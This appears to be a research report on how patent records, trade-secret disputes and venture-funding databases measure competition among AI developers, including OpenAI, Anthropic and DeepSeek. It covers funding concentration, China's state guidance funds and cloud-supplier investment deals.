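| Companies | Patents on inventions | Trade secrets |
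|---|---|---|
| All industries | 28.1 | 45.5 |
| Software publishers | 16.2 | 45.0 |
| Data processing and hosting | 25.0 | 47.8 |
| Research and development services | 46.6 | 55.6 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 59.2 | 64.7 |
| Companies with 25,000 or more employees | 58.3 | 66.7 |

Software publishers were nearly three times as likely to call trade secrets very important as they were patents, and 61.5 percent considered patents unimportant. The survey has no category for AI developers, so a company that trains large models might belong with the software publishers or with the research services, where the gap is much smaller. The answers also describe 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year. NCSES left the questions out of its 2023 survey because it rotates topics between odd and even years.

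Mezzanotti and Simcoe find that firms that patent make up less than 2 percent of American companies but carry out over 90 percent of the country's research. This gives some support to patent counts, since patent records include nearly all the big spenders. But the 90 percent covers everything those firms spend on research, whether or not it leads to patents. A company that patents its chat window and keeps its training methods secret would still have its entire research budget counted. Patent records are thus a reasonable guide to which large companies do research, but a much poorer guide to what they have discovered.

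### OpenAI's patents and its pledge

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, its founders wrote that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Content Generating AI*, 2024). By August 2024 the company had spent two years filing applications on the main uses of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), from the intellectual property blog IPKat. IPKat asked ChatGPT whether OpenAI had any patents, and it replied that the company had none, in keeping with its commitment to transparency. IPKat objected that the answer was wrong and that patenting is consistent with transparency, since applying for a patent means publishing the invention.

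OpenAI's 35 filings cover interfaces that combine text with other media, code generation, image generation and text editing. None covers a basic model design. WIPO infers from this that the company still relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, though OpenAI has not announced this. The count was made in late 2025 and would have missed most applications filed after about the middle of 2024. Even so, OpenAI would need to have filed hundreds more in that time to rank among WIPO's 25 largest owners of generative AI patents, since Sony, in last place, has 349 patent families. The same goes for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, which are also absent from the list.

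In October 2024 OpenAI published a pledge about how it would use its patents. In the version in *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to "only use our patents defensively", provided that the other party does not threaten or sue OpenAI, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The last condition is very broad. The pledge does not define "harm", which might include luring away OpenAI's customers.

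Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, suspects that OpenAI's pledge may turn out to be mostly public relations and compares it with Elon Musk's 2014 offer of Tesla's patents to everyone, which also left many questions open. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh doubts whether the pledge has legal force and adds that OpenAI can still sue over copyright, trade secrets and breaches of its terms of service. These rights matter most to a company that relies on secrecy, so OpenAI gave up little by making the pledge.

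Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought the pledge suggested that OpenAI might be preparing for infringement suits, in which it could countersue with its own patents. This resembles, on a tiny scale, the portfolio building that Hall and Ziedonis found among chip makers. But the lawyers expected some of the suits to come from patent-assertion entities, which make money by enforcing patents rather than selling products. Countersuing does not work against a firm with no products, and a company that fears such firms is not necessarily responding to a rival developer.

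DeepSeek instead published a paper explaining how it used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach its R1 model to reason. Once a method is public, nobody else can validly patent it, so publishing keeps a developer free to use its own idea without paying for a patent. But publishing doesn't show up in patent statistics, so nobody could have predicted from patent counts that DeepSeek would produce R1, one of the most closely watched AI releases of 2025.

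### Falling disclosure and disputes over secrets

American developers now publish less about their strongest models. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual report, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, mainly because the leading laboratories stopped reporting them. Companies produced over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, so academic publications cannot supply the missing details.

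Growing rivalry is an obvious explanation, since competitors can learn what to try from a dataset's size or a training schedule. Developers may also worry about misuse of their methods, or about giving copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Whatever the reason, the loss of information could itself affect how hard they compete. When a developer hides the length and scale of its training runs, competitors have a harder time telling whether it has slowed down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that kind of uncertainty can keep both sides racing.

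States also keep inventions secret. The US government can order the patent office to withhold an invention for national security or export control reasons, and about 6,500 such orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the National Science Board. That is few compared with the millions of American patents, and nobody outside the government knows how many of the orders concern AI, but the withheld inventions are the ones most relevant to military competition.

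Trade-secret lawsuits occasionally show outsiders what companies are hiding and from whom. They can be better evidence of rivalry than patents because a complaint usually names the competitor and becomes public at once, not after 18 months as patent applications typically do. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain source code and details of how xAI runs its data centres. OpenAI denied the allegation. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had alleged too little misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

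The case is good evidence that the two companies compete for the same engineers, but it does little to show that either has a secret worth stealing. Musk co-founded OpenAI and has fought it in court over other matters, so personal hostility may explain part of the dispute. A departing employee may also take files that the new employer never asks for or uses. Orrick advises AI companies to test job candidates with live technical interviews instead of looking at their past work, which reduces the risk of accidentally receiving a competitor's secrets.

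A criminal case shows competition between countries. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While setting up a company in China, Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and the data centres that use them. Google also owns patents on computing infrastructure, but they evidently did not disclose everything a competitor would want to know.

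The number of trade-secret lawsuits would be a poor measure of competition. Companies sue only if they notice the loss of a secret, and the potential award affects how often they sue. Mondaq's *Can you keep an AI secret* reports that many recent awards in trade-secret cases have exceeded $100 million. Awards of that size could encourage more lawsuits even if competition stayed the same.

### Alphabet, which patents heavily and also leads

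Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops frontier AI models and owns more generative AI patent families than any other American company. If secrecy were the better strategy for frontier developers, one might expect Alphabet to patent as little as OpenAI does.

Google's best-known AI patent did not keep competitors out. It covers the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Google filed a first application in 2017, shortly before its researchers described the design in a public paper, and received an American patent in October 2019. Since the paper revealed the design anyway, Google gave up no secrecy by patenting it. OpenAI and other competitors built their products with transformers, and Google brought no publicly known lawsuit over the patent in the six years after the grant. Google may be keeping the patent for defence, or may doubt that it would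 survive a challenge in court.

Company size explains Alphabet's portfolio better than technical leadership does. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that size explains more of the variation in patenting than any other characteristic they observed. Firms in their largest group rated patents three times as important as firms in their smallest did, and the pattern remained after they allowed for industry, age, research spending and the kind of innovation each firm produced. A large company has more products that someone could sue over and can spread the cost of a patent department across all of them. Alphabet sells advertising, phones, cloud computing and rides in driverless cars, and generative AI is useful in all of these businesses.

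Large firms also rely on secrecy. In the 2022 survey, companies with at least 25,000 employees valued patents far more than the average company did, but more of them rated trade secrets very important than gave patents that rating. Alphabet fits this pattern, since it patents on a large scale but withholds the training details of its strongest models.

The ranking of patent owners weakens the objection further, since SoftBank, which is not a frontier developer, ranks far above Alphabet, and OpenAI, which is a frontier developer, ranks far below it. Alphabet's patents show that it has put sustained effort into generative AI across many products. Showing that they also contribute to its lead would require finding patents that cover how its best models work and that competitors have had to design around. The transformer patent is the most likely candidate, but competitors do not seem to have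 had to design around it.

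## Funding records: how much start-ups raise, and how few raise most of it

Funding records capture some developers that patent records miss, because a laboratory can hide its training methods more easily than its fundraising. OpenAI, for example, has only 35 patent filings, but the main venture databases all recorded the $122 billion it raised in early 2026. However, the databases differ on how much start-ups raised, which start-ups are AI companies, and whether the number of deals is rising or falling.

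### How a round gets into a database

Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights collect reports of funding rounds from sources such as press releases and regulatory filings, and sell access to them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, analyses similar records from the data firm Preqin. These databases generally record the amount a company announces, which can differ from what it receives at the time. According to the quarterly *Venture Monitor* (2026) from PitchBook and the NVCA, the American venture industry's trade association, many of the largest rounds are paid in stages or include money investors had already promised. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026, for example, included $15 billion of earlier commitments.

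The databases also count different kinds of deal. PitchBook counts sales of shares to outside investors, including deals that mix shares with debt, but not pure loans. The OECD's method, explained in *Preqin data*, excludes deals in which one investor buys shares from another, because that money never reaches the start-up. Crunchbase includes private-equity rounds if the company has raised venture money before, according to definitions reprinted in CryptoRank's *Startup Funding Heats Up In October* (2025).

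These choices matter most for the largest deals. KPMG (2026) puts xAI's January 2026 funding round at $20 billion, while CB Insights puts it at $7.5 billion. CB Insights counts only equity and lists another $7.5 billion for xAI in October 2025, so it may have left out debt or split the money between two dates. The $12.5 billion gap is slightly more than the total private AI investment Lynch reported for China in 2025.

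Estimates of worldwide venture funding in the first quarter of 2026 range from $285.5 billion (CB Insights) to $305 billion (Crunchbase) and $330.9 billion (KPMG). But KPMG's figure for the previous quarter, $128.6 billion, was lower than CB Insights' figure. Funding therefore rose by 157 percent between the two quarters in KPMG's data and by about 100 percent in CB Insights' data.

Databases also revise their past figures as they learn of more deals. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* warns that continuous adjustments make it hard to compare new data with earlier reports. The OECD's 2021 study by Tricot acknowledges that its data do not include every deal and needed some extrapolation.

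The table shows how much some recent figures changed. The CB Insights figures come from two issues of its quarterly *State of Venture* (2026), one for 2025 and one for the first quarter of 2026. The earlier PitchBook figures come from the first-quarter *Venture Monitor* (2026). The earlier Crunchbase figures come from Reuters' *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) and Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates* (2026). The later Crunchbase figures are derived from comparisons in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

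| Figure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| World funding, fourth quarter of 2025 (CB Insights) | $151.6 billion | $142.3 billion |
| World deals, fourth quarter of 2025 (CB Insights) | 6,506 | 7,804 |
| US funding, 2025 (PitchBook) | $321.6 billion | $319.2 billion |
| US deals, 2025 (PitchBook) | 17,021 | 16,348 |
| AI share of world funding, third quarter of 2025 (Crunchbase) | 46% | 50% |
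| World funding, second quarter of 2026 (Crunchbase) | $205 billion | about $212 billion |

Revisions can create a false decline at the end of a series, as publication lag does with patents. CB Insights reported about 6,600 deals for the first quarter of 2026, the fewest since 2016 and 15 percent below the revised count for the quarter before. The first count for that earlier quarter was 6,506, and late reports raised it by about 20 percent. If they add as much again, the drop will disappear. The longer decline in this database is real, since even the revised counts fell by nearly half between early 2022 and early 2025.

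PitchBook, which adds an estimate for deals it has not yet found, shows the opposite trend for the United States. It estimates 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, a pace about 18 percent above 2025. Whether the number of funded start-ups suggests rising or falling competition therefore depends on the data source.

### Which companies count as AI companies

The share of venture funding that went to AI in 2025 ranges from just over a quarter to nearly two-thirds, depending on the source. The worldwide figures come from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, CB Insights, and the consulting firm Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026).

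| Source | Area | AI funding, 2025 | All venture funding, 2025 | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States | $209.0 billion | $319.2 billion | 65.5% |
| OECD | World | $258.7 billion | $427.1 billion | 61% |
| CB Insights | World | $226 billion | $469 billion | 48% |
| Bain | World | not given | not given | "more than a quarter" |

If Bain's AI share were exactly a quarter, applying it to the OECD's total for all venture funding would give an AI figure about $150 billion lower than the OECD's own. The OECD and CB Insights totals for all venture funding differ by only about 10 percent, so most of the disagreement probably comes from how each source defines AI. Bain seems to define it narrowly, since it lists robotics and semiconductors as separate sectors.

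The OECD labels a company as AI if Preqin has put it in an AI category or if its business description contains certain keywords. These include techniques such as "deep learning" and applications such as "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". The OECD intends the label for companies whose products rely significantly on AI, and many software firms could now fit that description.

PitchBook tags Stripe, which processes payments, and Rippling, which sells personnel software, as AI companies. It also tags Polymarket, where people bet on future events, but apparently not its competitor Kalshi. When a tagged company raises money, the whole round counts toward the AI total, even if AI accounts for a small part of the company's spending.

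Narrower labels have problems too. The OECD counts only $35.3 billion for generative AI in 2025, but CB Insights recorded $45 billion in the last quarter alone in rounds for OpenAI ($22.5 billion), Anthropic ($15 billion) and xAI ($7.5 billion). The OECD's total must therefore omit much of the money that went to the best-known developers of generative AI. Its keywords for this category include "text generation" and "chat gpt", so the OECD could miss a developer that describes itself simply as an AI research company.

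The choice of label also affects the apparent growth rate. In Bain's data, the AI share more than tripled in two years, from 7 percent in 2023 to more than 25 percent in 2025. The share in the OECD's data rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 61 percent in 2025, doubling in three years.

Founders have a financial reason to put "AI" in their company's description. In PitchBook's data for the first half of 2026, AI companies raising their Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding, had a median valuation of $83 million before the investment, compared with $44 million for other companies. AI companies may deserve higher valuations because they grow faster.

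In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied a similar temptation during the internet boom, using 95 listed companies that changed their names to include ".com" or another internet reference in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares outperformed the market by about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar regardless of how much of a company's business involved the internet, and they found no sign that it soon reversed.

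Venture investors are probably harder to fool than the public investors of 1999, because they can question the founders and inspect the product before they buy. But a keyword search can misclassify a company even when its investors understand what it does. If a payroll company adds a chatbot and rewrites its description, its entire next round counts as AI funding. A database that labels companies rather than deals will also relabel the company's old rounds, which raises past figures. This relabelling might explain some of the increase in Crunchbase's AI share for the third quarter of 2025.

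### A larger share of a smaller market

AI's share of venture funding rose partly because other venture funding collapsed. According to the OECD, AI companies raised $257.3 billion in 2021 and $258.7 billion in 2025, which is a decrease after inflation. Total venture funding fell from more than $800 billion to $427.1 billion over the same period, so AI's share roughly doubled.

According to PitchBook, US funding for AI companies rose from $121.2 billion in 2021 to $209.0 billion in 2025, while funding for other companies fell from about $237 billion to $110 billion. In the first half of 2026, AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion total, or 86 percent. Other companies raised about $57 billion, close to their 2025 pace, so the latest jump in AI's share came almost entirely from growth in AI funding.

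In Crunchbase's worldwide data, AI's share of venture funding has since fallen from 81 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (CryptoRank, 2026) to a little over 70 percent in the second and 64 percent in the third, or $102 billion of $159 billion. The share also fell in the United States. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* that AI accounted for 82.7 percent of US deal value in the first nine months, which implies about 69 percent for the third quarter alone.

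Dollar totals are better evidence of effort than shares are, and the American totals have grown far more than relabelling companies as AI could explain. American AI companies raised $355.9 billion in six months, of which about $218 billion went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were AI companies from the start. The others raised about $138 billion, two-thirds of what all American AI companies, including those two, raised in 2025.

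### How few companies raise most of the money

In the first quarter of 2026, five companies raised $195.6 billion of the $267.2 billion in US venture funding, or 73 percent. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the driverless-taxi company Waymo and the data company Databricks.

Megadeals, or rounds of $100 million or more, made up 87.5 percent of US funding in the first half of 2026. The share raised in smaller rounds fell from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026 because the largest rounds grew. Small start-ups as a group still raise about as much as before. Smaller rounds brought in about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which puts them on course for $103 billion for the full year.

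The concentration index, or Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of the total. It ranges from near 0, when many companies each have a small share, to 10,000, when one company has everything. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $95.6 billion ($30.6 billion in the first quarter, according to KPMG, and $65 billion in the second). Both companies belong in PitchBook's AI total, since PitchBook tags each as an AI company and attributes much of the half-year's surge in AI funding to them.

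OpenAI raised 34.3 percent of the $355.9 billion, which adds about 1,175 points to the index, and Anthropic raised 26.9 percent, which adds about 720, for a combined total of about 1,900. xAI and Waymo, which raised $20 billion and $16 billion, together add only about 50 more. Leaving out the $15 billion that investors had promised Anthropic earlier would lower the combined contribution of OpenAI and Anthropic to about 1,840.

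The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. That threshold is meant for market shares, usually measured by sales, and should not be applied to shares of funding. An index based on funding also omits Alphabet, which competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic but pays for its research out of revenue.

Funding also arrives in large, irregular amounts. If two equal competitors took turns raising $100 billion, one each year, the index would be 10,000 every year, the same as for a monopoly. Something similar happened in 2026. OpenAI raised about 46 percent of all US venture money in the first quarter, and Anthropic 11 percent. In the second quarter Anthropic raised about 45 percent, and OpenAI had no round among the seven of $1 billion or more. A company's share of funding can therefore change sharply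 within three months without a similar change in its market share.

Large rounds can also distort national totals, much as SoftBank's filings distorted Japan's patent figures. The OECD found that three deals made up about half of Britain's AI venture funding in 2025. In June 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $7.4 billion in a single round, more than half of China's 2025 total of $13.9 billion. DeepSeek had previously relied on money from its founder's hedge fund, so it would not have appeared on a list of well-funded start-ups until more than a year after its R1 model made it a prominent competitor.

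CB Insights thinks investors are "betting on winner-take-all dynamics", which would suggest that they expect intense rivalry. But some investors are backing several competing companies. According to CB Insights' list, the investment firm D. E. Shaw bought shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same quarter. An investor with stakes in both has less reason to care which one wins, and may expect the whole industry to grow.

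### Less money and more large rounds

Total funding can be a misleading measure. Crunchbase reports that worldwide venture funding fell 25 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $159 billion, while the number of companies raising $1 billion or more rose from 16 to a record 27.

Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter accounts for the difference. Funding for all other companies was about $147 billion that quarter and rose by about 8 percent in the third. Rounds of at least $1 billion averaged $6.8 billion in the second quarter and about $2 billion in the third, when the largest were $5 billion each.

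The concentration index fell much further than total funding. In the second quarter, Anthropic's share of worldwide funding alone added about 1,000 points to the index. In the third quarter, no company raised more than about 3 percent of the total, so the whole index was below about 150. The structure of the AI industry is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

More companies with large budgets should mean more potential rivals, even if total funding falls. In the contest model, too, the number of rivals is separate from their total spending. International Business Times reports that half of the quarter's money went to companies founded since 2022, and that frontier AI laboratories and data-centre companies were the most common types among the eight companies that raised at least $3 billion. This suggests that new competitors were entering, and is better evidence of growing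 rivalry than a record total would be.

The count of large rounds is still weak evidence of a race for general AI, because many of the 27 companies probably have other goals. Aerospace, robotics, semiconductor and energy companies raised at least $10 billion in each sector that quarter. Riley reports that seven of the 16 billion-dollar rounds in the second quarter went to frontier laboratories, including DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI in China. A count of these laboratories would be more useful, though it would miss any that didn't need to raise money that quarter.

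The two largest rounds of the third quarter, at $5 billion each, show why the purpose of the money matters. One went to Databricks, which sells software that companies use to manage and analyse their data. The other went to Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 to build a safe AI far more capable than people and planned no other product. Only the second investment was clearly a bet on something like general AI.

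### What funding booms reveal

Venture funding rises and falls sharply, and researchers have asked whether booms mainly finance bad companies. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared American start-ups that first raised venture money in busy and quiet markets between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in busy markets were less likely to go public. But those that did had higher valuations on the first day of trading, more patents and more citations per patent than public companies first funded in quiet markets.

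Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors back more companies in booms, and that these companies are riskier and more novel. One reason is that an early investor can try an uncertain idea cheaply if others are likely to fund the next stage. When money is scarce, a promising project may fail because nobody funds its second round, so early investors choose safer ideas. The pattern held even for the most experienced investors, which makes it harder to attribute to inexperienced newcomers.

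If the same is true of AI, the current boom is funding more unusual approaches than a quiet market would, and some of them may prove important for general AI. But the same finding implies that a higher proportion of these companies will fail. A boom is therefore a sign of more experiments, but weak evidence of how close any of them is to success.

The last cycle shows that funding can be a misleading measure of AI progress. According to the OECD, AI venture funding fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023. Progress was unusually visible in the same period, as OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the much stronger GPT-4. Interest rates had risen, and investors were retreating from start-ups of every kind.

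Investors in the 2021 boom also overvalued many start-ups. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in American companies that last raised money that year now sell second-hand at a discount of 59.1 percent. Today's investors may know more about AI than their predecessors knew about remote work or online medicine, but their valuations are still forecasts.

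A future fall in AI venture funding could also be misleading. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and then listed on the stock market, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have filed to list. Once a company lists, the databases no longer count the money it raises as venture funding. The quarterly total could therefore fall by tens of billions of dollars while these companies spend more.

### How patents help start-ups raise money

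Young chip firms told Hall and Ziedonis that patents helped them attract venture capital, and they were probably right. A start-up usually knows more about its technology than investors do, and a patent gives investors some evidence that the start-up has invented something it can protect.

Hsu and Ziedonis (2013), in *Resources as Dual Sources of Advantage*, studied 370 venture-backed American semiconductor start-ups. Investors gave higher valuations to those with more patent applications, and an earlier version of the paper estimated that doubling the number of applications was associated with a valuation about 28 percent higher. The link was stronger in early rounds and for founders who had not previously taken a company public. Investors have the least other information in these cases, which suggests that patents act partly as a signal.

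Some start-ups may be better at both inventing and raising money, so this correlation could arise even if investors ignored patents. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) addresses this problem using differences between American patent examiners. Some examiners accept many more applications than others, and chance largely determines which one an applicant gets. Start-ups with lenient examiners should therefore be about as good, on average, as those with strict ones, but more of them receive a patent.

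Farre-Mensa and colleagues found that winning a first patent raised a start-up's chance of getting venture funding over the next three years by about half. After five years, the winners' sales had grown 80 percent more, and their employment 55 percent more, than those of comparable start-ups whose applications were refused. The winners also produced more and better inventions. Because luck in which examiner a start-up got separated the two groups, the patents themselves must have caused much of the difference.

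Funding probably also increases patenting, since a start-up with more money can afford more research and more lawyers. Patenting and funding can therefore increase each other. If the US patent office became more willing to accept AI applications, as the *Desjardins* decision encourages it to do, more AI start-ups would receive patents, and some would then find it easier to raise money. Patent grants and the number of funded start-ups would both rise, even though at first only the examiners' application of the law had changed.

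A first patent is more likely to affect how many start-ups get funded than how much they raise in total. It can help an unknown company raise a few million dollars, but a patent is unlikely to matter much to investors considering a $122 billion round for OpenAI. Megadeals made up 87.5 percent of US venture funding in the first half of 2026, so patents can explain little of the recent surge in funding.

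## Money the venture figures miss or count twice

Venture records leave out most state spending, the money large companies spend on their own data centres, and the money listed companies raise by selling shares. They also include money that cloud and chip companies invest in their own customers, which other statistics can count again as sales when the customers use it to buy from those companies.

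### What the 23-fold gap measures

Stanford HAI, using data from the analytics company Quid, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures cover private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

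The gap between American and Chinese AI funding depends heavily on the period measured. American companies raised 23.1 times as much as Chinese ones in 2025, but only 5.7 times as much from 2013 to 2025 ($757.3 billion against $131.8 billion). Stanford HAI's growth rates imply 2024 totals of about $110 billion for American companies and $9.4 billion for Chinese ones, so the ratio roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. A few huge American rounds had a large effect. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than three times China's total for the year. The United States had 12 times as many newly funded AI companies as China.

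### China's guidance funds

The private figures leave out China's guidance funds. A government agency usually manages each fund and chooses its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales and outside partners, often state-owned companies or state banks. Many funds have instructions to invest locally.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual estimates of how much Chinese government funds invested between 2000 and 2023, which are $912 billion across all industries and $184 billion in AI firms. The researchers identified 1,863 government funds in Chinese investment databases and matched them with company registration records that name each firm's shareholders. About 73 percent of the money went first to other funds. For example, a city's fund might invest in a regional fund that buys shares in a robot maker, which would then appear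 to have no government backer. The researchers therefore traced shareholdings through up to four layers, and linked more than 90 percent of the money to companies that make products or provide services.

The researchers identified AI firms by searching registered business descriptions for keywords such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, and 9,623 of them received government venture money. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, mistakenly describes the money as going to all 1.4 million.

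The $184 billion averages about $19 million per funded firm, and because the keywords are so broad, much of it probably went to companies that have little to do with general AI. AI firms received 23 percent of the government funds' money and 21 percent of private funds' money, so the state funds favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did. That looks more like general industrial policy than a concentrated race for one technology.

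The meaning of the $912 billion figure is also unclear. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as money invested over the decade to mid-2023 and in another as the funds' total capital, which could include money the funds had not yet spent.

Government and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the AI firms, and the government money came first in about 71 percent of cases. That could be because government funds invest in younger firms. Beraja and colleagues have better evidence that private investors pay attention to the state's choices. When a government fund from a firm's home region invested directly, private money followed 21 percentage points more often than when one from elsewhere invested indirectly. The difference was larger for firms that had produced little software and so gave investors less to judge them by.

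Government funds picked weaker firms. Before the investment, firms with private backing had produced about three times as much AI software as those with government backing. The government-backed firms then grew faster in percentage terms but still produced less in total. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the results justify the cost, and warn that officials' freedom to choose investments invites corruption. The Wire China reports that American critics also see waste and corruption in China's earlier semiconductor funds, although the article argues that the country's innovation strategy has since changed. Wasted state money raises a funding total without adding much research.

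### Why the two totals do not add up

The $184 billion covers many years of Chinese state money, so it is not comparable with one year of American private money. Adding all of it to China's $12.4 billion for 2025 would understate the American lead that year, cutting it from 23-fold to about 1.5-fold. Spread evenly over a decade, it comes to about $18 billion a year, which is only a rough guide to 2025 because the data end in 2023 and the funds' AI investments had been growing since 2015.

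Comparing totals for the same years is fairer. The table's private totals for 2013–2023 are Stanford HAI's cumulative totals minus the figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23.1 |
| 2025, adding one average year of guidance-fund money | $285.9 billion | $30.8 billion | 9.3 |
| 2025, wrongly adding the whole $184 billion | $285.9 billion | $196.4 billion | 1.5 |
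| Private investment, 2013–2023 | $361.5 billion | $110.0 billion | 3.3 |
| 2013–2023, adding the $184 billion | $361.5 billion | $294.0 billion | 1.2 |

The last ratio is probably too low. Some of the state money dates from before 2013, and the keywords used to find Chinese AI firms may be broader than Quid's. Some money may also be counted twice, since a private database could record a round led by an intermediate fund without showing that the fund's money came from the state. Even so, the two countries' funding of AI companies was probably much closer up to 2023 than the 23-fold gap suggests, and most of that gap opened in 2024 and 2025.

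In March 2025 China announced a further state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. That figure is a planned amount covering several fields, so it does not belong in the 2025 total either.

### Public money elsewhere

The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The institute compares this 12-year total with a single year of private investment, $285.9 billion in 2025. The public money averaged $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of the 2025 private total, so including it would hardly change the American figure.

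European governments committed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over the same 12 years, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Spending has accelerated, and Britain committed $454 million in 2024 alone, more than a quarter of its 12-year total. The European figure covers only contracts, while the American one also includes grants, so the two are not strictly comparable.

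Governments also pay for computers. Europe and Central Asia had 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025, largely because of a joint European programme called EuroHPC. North America had 41 and China 85. These counts do not adjust for machine size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

Figures for private investment in American companies include some foreign state money. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A venture database records this as private investment in an American company. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, is a founding partner in Stargate, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

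Country rankings understate the role of states that invest abroad because they count funding by the location of the company that receives it. AI companies in the United Arab Emirates raised only $4.2 billion from 2013 to 2025, but that figure excludes what Emirati funds put into American projects. Assigning the money to the investors' home countries would reduce the American lead in funding. The researchers and models would still be in the United States, however, so a company's location remains the better guide to which country is closer to general AI.

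### How suppliers invest in their customers

AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and the companies that sell it often have cash to invest. In a typical deal, a cloud company buys shares in a developer, and the developer promises to buy the cloud company's services for years. The cloud company can then build data centres knowing it has a customer.

Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for shares in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on computing from the cloud company, and the cloud company spends that revenue on a data centre. Venture databases record $5 billion of funding, the developer reports $5 billion of computing costs, and the cloud company reports $5 billion of capital spending. Each figure is correct, but adding them together counts the same $5 billion three times.

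One deal announcement can include very different sums, as Anthropic and Amazon's did in April 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, on top of $8 billion it had already invested. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives more exact figures from the two companies' financial filings.

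| Part of the arrangement | Amount | Position at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's loans convertible into shares, 2023–2025 | $8 billion | Paid |
| Amazon's share purchases, April–June 2026 | $10 billion | Paid |
| Further financing from Amazon | up to $15 billion | Conditional |
| Anthropic's spending on AWS, May 2026–April 2036 | at least $110 billion | Due over ten years |

These sums add up to $143 billion, but Anthropic had received only $18 billion from Amazon. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic must pay the $110 billion minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B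 for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity.

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's April share purchase valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion. At the higher valuation, Amazon's $5 billion of shares would have been worth about $11 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price partly to secure scarce computing power. If so, the valuation reflects the terms of a supply contract as well as Amazon's view of the company.

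Pledges can also cause double counting within the venture figures. Of Amazon's $10 billion in share purchases, $5 billion was part of Anthropic's $65 billion second-quarter round and came from the $20 billion Amazon had offered in April. Counting both the April offer and the round in full would count that $5 billion twice. Microsoft and Nvidia pledged up to $15 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, and part of that money was in the $30 billion round of February 2026. CB Insights lists exactly $15 billion for Anthropic in the last quarter of 2025, so it may have counted the pledge before the money arrived.

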